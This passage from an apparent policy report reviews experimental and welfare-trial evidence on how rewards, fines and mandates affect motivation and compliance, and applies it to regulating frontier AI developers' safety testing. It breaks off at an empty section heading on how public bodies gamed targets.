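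These models of people may fit companies best when applied to reputation, although reputation isn't intrinsic motivation, since its benefits come from outside. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a good reputation can have practical value, such as making someone a more attractive partner. A developer known for caution may find it easier to recruit researchers or win cautious customers. Running a safety test voluntarily does more to earn that reputation than running the same test under a subsidy or legal duty. To stand out, the developer would have to do visibly more than the law requires.

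Organisations sometimes respond as these theories suggest. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite fines in Norway that were meant to shorten hospital stays but lengthened them, and an English policy that greatly reduced stays by appealing to hospital managers' pride and shame. However, hospitals are not companies racing for a market, and it was the managers who felt the pride and shame, not the hospitals as organisations.

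Frey and Jegen think it unsurprising that studies of workplaces in competing firms find little crowding out, since successful firms presumably learn to use incentives in a supportive way. Firms that don't learn may fail partly for that reason. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because a company will soon see its revenue suffer if staff lose interest in selling, but may not notice for years that they have stopped making unrewarded safety checks. Skipping those checks may even let it release products sooner.

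## Experiments on rewards, fines and motivation

In the models of lost commitment, whether an incentive helps or backfires depends on things that are hard to observe, such as how much a person cares about her reputation. Experimenters can measure the effect directly by randomly choosing who receives the incentive. Most of these experiments have strangers play a game for cash or give people a task they enjoy. A few took place in day-care centres, in schools and on Wikipedia.

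### Rewards and punishments in the same game

Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2003), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, compared no incentives, rewards only, punishments only, and both together. A proposer divided $2.40 with a responder and had to give away at least 40 cents. In the three conditions with incentives, the responder could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, to lower them, or to do either. Each cent spent changed the proposer's earnings by 5 cents. Participants made ten decisions, always with a new partner, so a responder gained nothing later by rewarding or punishing. If everybody had cared only about money, no responder would have paid and every proposer would have offered 40 cents.

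Responders did pay to reward and punish proposers. Rewards alone had little effect on how much proposers offered and punishments alone had some, but the two together had a much larger effect. Responders bought fewer rewards when they could also punish. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to the higher offers in the mixed condition, which made an otherwise generous offer look ordinary. The combined effect on offers is the most direct experimental support for a mixed regime, although it comes from strangers dividing a few dollars.

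*Mixing the Carrots with the Sticks* (Nikiforakis and Mitchell, 2013) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment with 327 students in Melbourne. One player divided 100 units with a receiver who had no say. A third player, who had 65 units of his own, could spend them to raise or lower the divider's earnings by 2 units for each unit spent. Third players who could do both punished less than those who could only punish, and rewarded less than those who could only reward. Many apparently expressed disapproval by withholding a reward, which cost them nothing. But the dividers were no more generous when third players could do both. They played only once, whereas Andreoni's proposers had ten rounds to learn how responders reacted, which may explain the difference.

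David Rand and his colleagues ran a public goods game in which each of four players received 20 units a round and chose how much to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player lost 0.6 of each unit she contributed while the group gained 0.6. *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009) reports that both rewards and punishments raised cooperation, but rewards left the groups richer. In groups that could use both, Rand and colleagues found that rewards raised contributions and punishments did not. The rules of the game partly explain the extra wealth, because a player who spent 4 units on a reward gave the recipient 12, whereas a tax credit only moves money from taxpayers to a company.

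People also seem to like a mixed regime once they have seen it work. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 players choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without either power. Most moved to the first group, which cooperated more and earned more. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories. The result held fully in five and was weaker, but in the same direction, in the other two. The design had no group with only one power, so it can't separate the effect of combining rewards and punishments from the effect of having any sanctions.

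### Average effects in cooperation games

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange pooled 187 results from games of this kind. The table gives the average gain in cooperation over a control group, in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

| Type of game | Punishments | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Played once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
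| Played repeatedly | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Incentive costs the giver something | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Incentive is free to the giver | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Other players impose it | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| An outside authority imposes it | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The overall gap between punishments and rewards was not statistically significant, and only 33 of the 187 results concerned rewards. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, also found it unclear which works better. It notes, however, that a later meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, again found that incentives raise cooperation.

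Balliet and colleagues suggest that costly incentives work better because they show that the giver wants the group to succeed. When they allowed for cost, it no longer mattered whether players or an outside authority imposed the incentive. The results for repeated games fit Scholz's point about regulators. Punishment had an effect size of 1.02 on cooperation when players stayed with the same group and 0.37 when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round. Punishment had a large effect in Australian studies and none in Russian ones.

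The meta-analysis leaves out conditions that combined rewards with punishments, so it can't show whether a mixture is better than either alone. It also measures cooperation, not net benefit, and groups can cooperate more and still lose money on the punishments. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, with 7,100 online participants, to find when punishment leaves groups better off. Punishment was most effective when players could talk to each other, which gives some support to Ayres and Braithwaite's preference for continued dialogue with companies.

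### The day-care fine

The best-known case of a fine that backfired comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted the parents who were late for pick-up each week for 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then just under $3, for each child whose parent was at least ten minutes late. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. The centres withdrew it in the seventeenth week. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

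| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled after the fine was introduced and did not fall when it ended. A popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not depend on guilt. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as expel the child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and they still knew this after it ended. Similarly, an AI developer unsure how tough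 a regulator is could learn from a small fine that it has little to fear.

Either explanation would account for both the rise and its persistence. The study covers one city and tracks lateness for only four weeks after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that other fines would have the same effect, and they think a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. The fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves and didn't change their moral view of being late. However, people who aren't actually stuck at work at closing time may not predict their own behaviour well.

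A French city that began fining parents for being late had a better result in practice, with fewer delays after a year. It had consulted parents beforehand and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Since the city did all of this at once, nobody can tell which part mattered most.

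### Control and distrust

Parents in Haifa may have inferred something from the fine itself. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested whether people react to the distrust that a rule implies. An agent had 120 points and chose how many to give to a principal, who received double the amount. Beforehand, the principal could require at least 10 points or leave the choice open. Agents gave about 23 points on average when left free and 17.5 when the principal set the minimum. Most of those who gave less said that the minimum showed distrust or limited their freedom. Agents gave more when the experimenters set the same minimum for everyone than when their own principal chose it. This fits the idea that a rule aimed at one party signals more distrust than a general one.

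Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They again found that some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but the loss was usually smaller than what principals gained by forcing selfish agents to give something.

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) tested threats in a trust game. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the investor stated how much he wanted back. In one condition he could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less. Trustees returned about 41 per cent of the tripled money when no fine was possible and 30 per cent when the investor threatened one. When the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to, they returned 48 per cent. Threats reduced returns the most when the investor asked for an unfairly large share.

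The trustees may have resented the threat, but they may also have calculated that they would keep more by paying the fine. If an investor wants 15 units back and the fine is 4, a trustee who returns nothing ends up 11 units better off. Other experimenters later let chance decide whether the threat applied, so trustees could learn nothing about the investor from it, and they reacted in much the same way. When the request was large compared with the fine, most returned nothing, and when it was small they typically returned what the investor had asked for. This suggests that the fine's size mattered more than what the threat implied about the investor.

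Being able to punish someone can also change how the punisher behaves. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that players who could punish a partner showed less trust and offered a lower wage, and the partner then cooperated less. Strong punishments that the punisher had committed to in advance produced the best results, though even these usually cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. A regulator that gained the power to fine could make the same mistake if it stopped offering the help and flexibility that had kept companies cooperative.

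Official incentives may also weaken the pressure that people put on each other. Fuster and Meier, in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, let players in a public goods game punish free riders, and in one condition paid everyone extra for contributing. With the payments, players punished free riders less harshly and contributed no more on average. Engineers at an AI company might similarly stop objecting to a colleague's shortcuts once the company offers a bonus for avoiding them.

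### Rewards for enjoyable work

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) tested a reward similar to the gold stars in Frey and Jegen's violin story. They chose nursery-school children who liked drawing and promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing. One to two weeks later, these children spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for children who had received no certificate and about 18 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise.

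Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments on how rewards affect intrinsic motivation. Most measured it by how long people kept up an activity when they were free to stop and no longer expected a reward. Expected rewards reduced this time by 0.40 standard deviations when given for doing the task, 0.36 for finishing it and 0.28 for doing it well. Praise increased it by 0.33. Surprise rewards and rewards for dull tasks had no reliable effect. Rewards reduced motivation more in children than in college students.

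The main critics were the psychologists Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger, who argued that rewards do harm only in narrow conditions. A 2001 meta-analysis of 145 experiments by Cameron, Banko and Pierce also found that expected rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks when they were only loosely tied to performance. But rewards increased the time people chose to spend on dull tasks, and rewards for reaching a clear standard often did no harm. The two camps disagree more about which findings to emphasise than about the overall pattern. If this pattern applies to AI developers, paying for repetitive tests would carry little risk of reducing motivation, while paying researchers to investigate odd model behaviour that already fascinates them would carry more.

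Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) studied how well people perform while an incentive is in place, pooling 183 samples with more than 212,000 people. People with higher intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they also had an incentive. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when pay depended directly on performance. These correlations don't prove that motivation caused the better work. They are also compatible with the findings of Deci and his colleagues, since someone can work well for a bonus and still lose interest when it ends.

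### Public duty and a nuclear waste site

Money may have a different effect when people see an action as a duty. In 1993 Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents in central Switzerland, where the authorities were considering a site for a nuclear waste store. About 51 per cent said they would accept it in their community. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident compensation of between about 2,200 and 6,500 dollars a year. Acceptance fell to about 25 per cent. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one accepted.

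Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the payment had displaced a sense of civic duty. They considered whether people took a generous offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, as Bénabou and Tirole's model would predict, and found little evidence of it. But the survey asked each person first without an offer of money, and the answers were not binding. Some people may have refused the money to avoid appearing to sell their consent, which would reflect concern for their reputation rather than a weaker sense of duty. The survey is therefore good evidence that payment can undermine an appeal to duty, but weaker evidence about why.

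### Awards that worked and awards that failed

Recognition avoids some of these problems because it involves no money. *The Effect of Centralized Financial and Social Incentives on Cooperative Behavior*, a 2021 study, points out that experiments on incentives from a central authority have mostly tested money, although governments and companies also use public praise and shaming.

Gallus (2017) tested the effect of recognition alone on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing new volunteers. She took about 4,000 newcomers who had made useful contributions and gave a random subset a badge and a place on a public list. The badge had no cash value and was unlikely to help editors' careers because they use pseudonyms. Newcomers with a badge were 20 per cent more likely to be active in the following month, and a smaller difference lasted for a year.

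Gallus later tested awards with Robinson, Lee and Rogers in an experiment on 15,329 American school pupils, published in 2021. Some pupils could win an award for perfect attendance in a coming month. The offer had no effect on average, and attendance fell after the scheme ended. Other pupils received a surprise award for good attendance in the past, and they then missed more school. Follow-up surveys suggested that the awards made pupils think perfect attendance was unusual and not expected of them, so the winners felt they had already done more than enough. A public award for testing models before release could similarly mislead developers into thinking that testing is optional.

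Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016) found both gaming and lost motivation in one award scheme. An industrial laundry entered workers with perfect attendance into a monthly draw for a gift card. Workers became more punctual, but only in periods when they could still win. Those who had been punctual or productive before the scheme became 6 to 8 per cent less productive, perhaps because the company was now rewarding others for what they had always done. Comparing the plant with others in the same company, the researchers estimated that the scheme lowered its overall productivity by 1.4 per cent. The scheme was not randomly assigned, so other changes at the plant may have played a part.

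### What makes an incentive backfire

The effect of a reward depends heavily on its size. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students a fixed payment to take part in a test of 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students offered no further reward answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those offered an extra 0.1 shekel per correct answer averaged only 23.1, while those offered 1 shekel averaged 34.7. Raising the reward to 3 shekels brought no further improvement, with an average of 34.1.

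Weak penalties can have a similar effect. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked people to act as factory managers who had agreed with their competitors to cut pollution. Managers who faced a small fine and a low chance of inspection cut less than managers who faced no fine, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision than an ethical one. Balliet and colleagues put the drop in cooperation at 0.43 and 0.67 standard deviations in the study's first two experiments. The study is the closest laboratory work to a company under regulation, although the decisions were hypothetical.

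The wording of an incentive can affect whether people feel controlled by it. Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983) gave students the same reward for solving puzzles well, but told some only that they had done well and others that they had done as they should. The students told "should" later spent less of their free time on the puzzles.

People also consider why someone is punishing them. In the experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), 3,099 participants chose whether to split $20 evenly with another player while a third person could punish them. They were significantly less likely to share when the punisher earned money by punishing. The bounties that Bova and his colleagues modelled for auditors would pay them in the same way, and a regulator funded by its fines might lose companies' goodwill for the same reason.

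Incentives are also more likely to do harm when people already do what is being rewarded. The laundry's most punctual workers could not become more punctual, but they could become less committed. In contrast, when Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid students to go to the gym eight times in a month, attendance stayed higher after the payments stopped, and the whole increase came from students who had not been regular visitors. This evidence suggests that a reward for testing would be more useful for a developer that hardly tests than for one whose engineers already test thoroughly, unless the reward is for work beyond what those engineers do now.

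### Small stakes, single people and short periods

The stakes in these games were far smaller than the revenue from an early model release. When doing right costs a few cents, guilt and pride can easily outweigh money, but they may count for less when the cost is hundreds of millions of dollars. Even with small sums, punishment in the pooled cooperation games had an effect of about 0.75 when participants played for cash and 0.31 when the money was hypothetical. Surveys and imagined scenarios may therefore exaggerate how badly people react to incentives.

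The participants also decided alone, while a company decides in meetings and with advice from lawyers. Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed experiments that compared individuals with groups and found that groups generally acted more selfishly and calculated better. A board is therefore less likely than a parent in Haifa to react to a fine out of hurt pride, and more likely to treat it as a price. The experiments on individuals are a better guide to how the engineers and managers under that board behave.

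Participants in the games also had little chance to cheat, since the experimenters saw every contribution. Unlike developers, they could not lobby for a softer rule or choose which results to report. The experiments were short. Most laboratory studies lasted about an hour, and the day-care study ended after 20 weeks. Gallus followed Wikipedia's volunteers for a year, but a company's habits of caution may take longer to form or decay.

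## Trials of welfare-to-work programmes that mix support and sanctions

Welfare-to-work programmes affect a family's income for months or years, whereas most of the laboratory games lasted an hour and paid a few dollars. A government pays benefits to people with little or no income and asks them to do something in return, such as apply for jobs, attend a course or take a work placement. It may cut the benefits of anyone who refuses, which is called a sanction. Most programmes also offer help, such as advice or child care, and some let people who find a job keep part of their benefits.

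A wage supplement is a reward and a sanction is a penalty. Advice and training are better described as support, since they make compliance easier but don't pay for it. A public laboratory where AI developers could test their models would also be support.

These programmes are probably the best-tested mixtures of support and sanctions. Berlin (2002), in *What Works in Welfare Reform*, drew on 29 evaluations covering about 150,000 people in 11 American states and two Canadian provinces. Nearly all the evaluations used a lottery to assign people to the new programme or the old rules, so their results, unlike those from the federal flag scheme for safe workplaces, don't depend on who chose to join.

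### Four groups in Minnesota

The Minnesota Family Investment Program (MFIP) began as a trial in seven counties in April 1994. Miller, Knox and colleagues (2000), in *Reforming Welfare and Rewarding Work*, followed its participants for up to three years for the research organisation MDRC. The old system, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), reduced a family's benefits by nearly a dollar for each dollar earned, while MFIP reduced them more slowly. Under both systems, a single mother of two with no job received $769 a month. Working 20 hours a week at $6 an hour raised her income by $255 under AFDC and $492 under MFIP. Working 40 hours a week raised it by $539 and $687, so MFIP improved the return on part-time work more than on full-time work.

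The mandate applied to single parents who had received welfare for at least 24 of the previous 36 months. They had to take part in job search or training unless they worked about 30 hours a week or had a good reason not to, such as a baby under one. The penalty for refusing was a 10 per cent cut in the grant, or about $77 a month for the mother without a job.

The lottery divided more than 14,000 families into groups. Single parents in the three urban counties could be assigned to any of three main groups, and a fourth group existed only in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis.

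| Group | Benefit rules | Job services | Penalty for not taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MFIP | New, more generous to workers | Compulsory after two years on welfare | 10% cut in the grant |
| Incentives only | New, more generous to workers | Older state programme, mostly voluntary | None for most people |
| AFDC | Old | Older state programme, mostly voluntary | None for most people |
| AFDC without services | Old | None | None for most people |

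The fourth group served to test the older job services and is not part of the main analysis. The comparison between the first two groups matters most here because it shows what the mandate added to a reward already in place.

No group had the mandate without the reward, so the trial can't show what the mandate would have achieved alone. Miller and colleagues explain why that effect could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. Case managers used the compulsory meetings to explain that people would now be better off working, which may have made the mandate more effective than it would have been under the old rules. But some people would have responded to either the mandate or the reward, and the mandate's measured effect leaves them out because the reward had already moved them into work.

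### What the mandate added to the reward

Among long-term recipients, 49.9 per cent of the MFIP group worked in an average quarter, compared with 36.9 per cent of the AFDC group. The MFIP group earned 23 per cent more, and its combined income from work and welfare was 15 per cent higher. These figures cover all seven counties and roughly the first two and a quarter years.

Recent applicants, who had been on welfare for less than two years or were just applying, gained much less. In an average quarter, 55.3 per cent of them worked under MFIP and 52.1 per cent under AFDC. They earned an average of $1,470 a quarter under MFIP and $1,509 under AFDC, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For most of the period, the majority of them had the reward without the mandate. Some took jobs because of the reward, but others who would have worked anyway used the extra money to cut their hours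 or take lower-paid work.

Recent applicants differ from long-term recipients in many ways, so this contrast can't isolate the effect of the mandate. The lottery made the three urban groups alike at the start, so comparing them does isolate it. The table covers long-term recipients in the urban counties.

| Outcome, average per quarter | AFDC | Incentives only | Full MFIP | Added by the reward | Added by the mandate |
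|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, year 1 | 32.8% | 39.8% | 46.0% | +7.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Employed, year 2 | 39.3% | 42.9% | 53.2% | +3.6 points | +10.2 points |
| Employed, first 9 months of year 3 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 56.2% | +3.6 points | +7.9 points |
| Earnings, year 1 | $537 | $586 | $699 | +$50 | +$113 |
| Earnings, year 2 | $913 | $863 | $1,129 | −$50 | +$266 |
| Earnings, first 9 months of year 3 | $1,298 | $1,251 | $1,441 | −$48 | +$191 |

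(Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

The reward accounted for slightly more than half of the employment gain in the first year, but the mandate accounted for most of it after that. All three of the mandate's effects on earnings were statistically reliable, while none of the reward's were. In a survey after three years, 30 per cent of the incentives-only group said their current or latest job was part-time, compared with 18 per cent of the AFDC group. The mandate, by contrast, moved people into full-time work.

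Miller and colleagues credit the incentives with most of the fall in poverty. The mandate could not have done this alone, since under the old rules a mother who found work because of it would have lost most of what she gained. The mandate and the incentives each made up for a weakness in the other, which is Gunningham and Sinclair's condition for adding a second instrument.

Results for two-parent families show that adding a reward for work to an existing duty to look for it can reduce work. The old system, AFDC, already required one parent in most of these families to look for work, so MFIP mainly changed the payments and the rules on who qualified. Among couples already on welfare, combined earnings fell by 18 per cent, because in some families one partner stopped working or worked less. The programme seems to have had a different benefit, since 67 per cent of these couples were married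 and living together after three years, compared with 48 per cent under AFDC.

### Who would have worked anyway, and who aimed at the threshold

Among long-term recipients in the trial, about three quarters of those working under MFIP (36.9 out of every 49.9) would have been working under AFDC anyway. Among recent applicants the share was about 94 per cent. Many of these people, though not all, earned little enough to receive a supplement. MFIP cost between $1,600 and $3,800 more per family each year than AFDC, mostly in higher benefits and longer health cover.

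Some participants seem to have aimed for the number of hours set by the rules. In a survey after one year, more MFIP parents reported working exactly 30 hours a week, which was enough to release them from the mandate. By the third year, most of the extra full-time work was in jobs of 35 hours or more. These parents were doing real work, so this was hardly gaming, but it shows that people may aim for a threshold, at least for a while.

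MFIP had little trouble with false reports, because the evaluation relied mainly on earnings that employers reported to the state. Even so, the mandate increased the share of people who had worked at some point by 5.9 percentage points according to employers' records, but by 1.7 points according to the survey, an increase that was not statistically reliable. Miller and colleagues suggest that the reward led many people into small part-time jobs, which employers are less likely to report. The gap could also be due to chance.

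In the trial, long-term recipients with children aged two to nine reported that their children had fewer behaviour problems and did better at school than mothers under AFDC reported. They also reported less domestic abuse. Under the multitask model, the concern was that parents rewarded for paid work would neglect unrewarded tasks such as looking after their children, but the extra income may have made up for the lost time. A developer's managers might likewise spend a reward for required tests on other safety work, but they would not have to.

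### Mandates, supplements and time limits compared

In 1996 the US Congress replaced AFDC with a system that limited most families to five years of federally funded benefits. States could design their own programmes, and most combined mandates, supplements and time limits. Berlin compares the three packages by their average effect on a family's yearly finances.

| Package | Programmes | Earnings | Benefits | Income |
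|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, job search first | 4 | +$550 | −$500 | −$100 |
| Mandate, education first | 7 | +$300 | −$350 | −$150 |
| Mandate, job search or education to suit the person | 1 | +$1,150 | −$700 | +$150 |
| Mandate and supplement | 2 | +$650 | +$650 | +$1,300 |
| Mandate, supplement and time limit, before the limit | 2 | +$550 | +$250 | +$800 |
| The same, after the limit | 2 | +$450 | −$400 | 0 |

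(Berlin rounds to the nearest $50, and income includes food stamps.)

Every package raised earnings. In programmes with only a mandate, families lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages, while the government saved money. The most successful of these programmes returned more than $2 to public budgets for every $1 spent. Supplements raised family income considerably but cost the government more. In programmes with time limits, income rose while the supplement lasted, but the gain disappeared when benefits ended.

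The fourth row is weaker evidence for mixing rewards and sanctions than it looks, because it averages MFIP with the Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project, which had no sanctions. That project offered people who left welfare for full-time work half the difference between their earnings and a target, for up to three years. It raised earnings by $653 a year, close to the $696 for long-term recipients in MFIP. Rewards alone therefore raised earnings about as much as rewards combined with the threat of sanctions, though the two programmes were in different countries and had different designs.

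The programmes' design may explain much of this. Minnesota's reward was available for only a few hours' work, and without the mandate some people worked only that much. The Canadian project paid nothing for less than 30 hours a week, so its condition partly served the same purpose as Minnesota's mandate. This fits Trager and Emery-Xu's argument for paying developers for the level of safety they reach.

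The rows also compare programmes in different places, and the programmes were not randomly assigned to those places. The third row describes a single programme in Portland, Oregon, whose staff urged people to hold out for jobs that paid more than the minimum wage and came with benefits such as health insurance. A similar programme in Florida achieved only modest gains, so Portland's success may owe more to how the programme was run than to its combination of services.

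### More sanctions, up to a point

The National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies (NEWWS) covered 11 programmes that relied on mandates. Some imposed sanctions on more than a quarter of their recipients, and others on fewer than 5 per cent. The stricter group had higher participation, larger gains in employment and earnings, and larger savings. Within the stricter group, however, programmes that imposed more sanctions did not have higher participation.

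Berlin gives two possible reasons for the levelling-off. Sanctions fell most often on people with little education, long spells on welfare and several obstacles to finding a job. Scattered evidence also suggested that some people broke the rules because they didn't understand them. The compliance condition assumes someone who knows the rule and could follow it, even if doing so is a burden. For people who can't, a larger expected penalty only adds hardship. NEWWS can't separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of the accompanying services. With 11 programmes, the levelling-off is a rough pattern, not a measured threshold.

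Even a well-run programme cannot have everyone participating at once, because some people are always ill, caring for a relative or waiting for a course to start. The federal government nevertheless set states high participation targets. States met them largely because the targets were lowered as the number of recipients fell.

### How the effects faded

Most programmes lost much of their effect by the fourth and fifth years. The table gives the gain in quarterly employment over the control group, in percentage points.

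| Programme | Instruments | Years 1–3 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Rapids, job search first | Mandate | +5.9 | −0.2 |
| Riverside, job search first | Mandate | +7.4 | +2.9 |
| Portland | Mandate | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project | Reward | +7.3 | +3.4 |
| Florida's Family Transition Program | Mandate, reward, time limit | +6.3 | +1.6 |
| Connecticut's Jobs First | Mandate, reward, time limit | +8.6 | +8.3 |

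(Follow-up ended after four years in Connecticut and four and a half in Florida and Canada.)

The programmes' effects faded without large numbers of participants returning to welfare. In Grand Rapids, employment in the control group rose from 39 to 55 per cent, so the programme had mainly brought forward jobs that many people would have found later. In the Canadian project, control-group employment also rose, and some people who had taken the supplement lost their jobs. The project's income gain had largely disappeared by the middle of the fifth year, after the three years of payments had ended.

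The Canadian result is a modest test of crowding out. If the payments had destroyed people's willingness to work for its own sake, employment in the programme group should have fallen below the control group's once the money stopped. It stayed 3.4 points higher on average, although the gap was closing. But nobody measured motivation directly, and most participants had not been working before, so the payments had little existing habit to damage. The students whom Charness and Gneezy paid to go to the gym likewise had little habit to lose.

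### Living under a strict or supportive office

Trials compare people inside a programme with people outside it, so they show less about how sanctions affect someone who never receives one but knows that the local office imposes them often. Arni, van den Berg and Lalive (2017), in *Treatment versus regime effects of carrots and sticks*, studied this using Swiss records of 131,037 spells of unemployment among 91,705 men between 2000 and 2005. They distinguish the treatment effect on a man who attends a course or loses benefit from the regime effect on everyone whose office or caseworker uses such measures often, including men who never experience one. They count training and help with job search as carrots, and benefit sanctions and compulsory work placements as sticks.

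Swiss employment offices and caseworkers have considerable freedom over how often they use support and sanctions. Many offices assign job seekers to caseworkers by industry, occupation or workload, so whether similar men got a strict or a lenient caseworker was more or less a matter of chance. This is weaker than assigning them by lottery, and offices may have differed in other ways, although Arni and colleagues compared offices within the same local labour market and accounted for five years of past earnings.

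Arni and colleagues estimated how likely a man was to receive each measure within two years if nothing else happened first. Counting how often an office used a measure would have been misleading, because many men found work before the office could use it on them. The estimated likelihood averaged 58 per cent for the carrots and 53 per cent for the sticks, compared with actual rates of 22 and 19 per cent.

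Men who attended a supportive programme later earned about 164 francs a month more than similar men, while those who received a sanction or work placement earned about 274 francs less. Both kinds of programme kept participants unemployed for longer, though for sanctions and placements this was because of the placements. But men left unemployment sooner when their office or caseworker made more use of either kind. An evaluation of only the men who received a penalty would have missed how the threat of one affected everyone else.

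The next table shows what Arni and colleagues estimate would happen if offices and caseworkers moderately changed how often they used each kind of measure (by half a standard deviation from the middle of the range).

| Change in regime | Time unemployed | Later earnings | Cost to unemployment insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More carrots and more sticks | 27 days shorter | About 1% higher | 9.3% lower |
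| More carrots, fewer sticks | 3 days longer | About 6% higher | 2.1% higher |
| Fewer carrots, more sticks | Almost unchanged | About 6% lower | 0.7% lower |

Using more support and more sanctions together shortened unemployment by more than their separate effects would suggest. The evidence for a similar effect on earnings is weak. Arni and colleagues describe it as significant at the caseworker level, but their table does not mark it as significant, and at the office level the effect is negative. The mixture is therefore best for getting people off benefits quickly, while a mainly supportive regime is best for the men's later earnings.

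Arni and colleagues also point out that the sanction rate can be an unreliable measure of a regime's strictness. An office may impose no sanctions because it never checks job applications, or because it checks them all and threatens penalties harsh enough that everybody complies. They argue that Swiss sanctions were moderate enough for the rate to indicate strictness, but elsewhere a rate near zero could mean either.

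The damage to earnings fits the wider research. *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (Pattaro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 94 quantitative studies from high-income countries. Labour market studies consistently found that sanctions increased employment, but also that they led to worse and less stable jobs in the longer term and pushed more people out of the workforce. Other studies linked sanctions to material hardship and poorer health. Pattaro and colleagues judged the evidence generally poor, particularly on these wider effects, because few studies could establish cause. Job seekers under threat of sanctions can satisfy the rule by taking the first available job, even if a longer search would have found a better one.

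### What carries over to AI developers

The Minnesota trial is a reasonable argument for combining any reward for safety work with a legal minimum. A tax credit for testing could let a developer do a little testing, collect the money and stop, much as some parents settled for part-time jobs. A duty to complete a full set of tests would prevent this, and so might a credit payable only for the full set. Such a duty could still leave gaps. In two-parent families, the requirement applied to only one parent, so the other could cut back on work. A developer could similarly take staff from safety work that the law did not cover.

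Threat effects should be at least as strong among frontier developers as among benefit claimants. Developers employ lawyers who read every enforcement decision, and there are so few developers that each would soon hear how a regulator had treated another. The Swiss warning is therefore relevant too. If California's Attorney General brought no cases under SB 53 for three years, the public could not tell from that alone whether developers were following their frameworks or nobody was checking.

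A distant penalty may influence behaviour less than an immediate one. Berlin found only limited evidence that people left welfare early to save their remaining months of eligibility under a time limit, perhaps because the supplement made staying on welfare attractive. Audit duties that start years after a law passes could likewise have little influence on AI releases planned for the next few months.

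Fading effects are harder to allow for in AI regulation. In the trials, a control group showed that many participants would have found work anyway. Frontier developers have no control group, so a regulator that saw testing increase after a new law could easily credit the law with a change that customers, insurers or an alarming incident would have produced within a few years. Bringing precautions forward may still be valuable if dangerous models arrive in the meantime.

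The penalties for welfare recipients and AI developers differ greatly in size. Minnesota cut the grant of a family living in poverty by 10 per cent every month. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, 1 million dollars, is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any developer the law covers. Welfare recipients also can't lobby against the rules, as technology groups did in New York. Recipients pushed out of the system by sanctions leave the workforce, whereas a developer that finds a law too strict could move its staff abroad or keep its best model for internal use, where the rules on release might not apply.

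A welfare programme can also succeed by improving average outcomes. MFIP counted as a success although about half of its long-term recipients were not working in a typical quarter. A regime for frontier developers might cover five or ten companies, and if one skipped its tests and released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the others' good conduct would not make up for it.

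## How public bodies and contractors gamed their targets

The 1996 law that abolished AFDC set targets for American states as well as for welfare families. AFDC's replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), divides about $16.5 billion in federal money among the states each year. A state can lose part of its share if too few of its welfare families are in work. States, like AI developers, report their own results and can lobby for easier rules.

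### A target of 50 per cent that fell to zero

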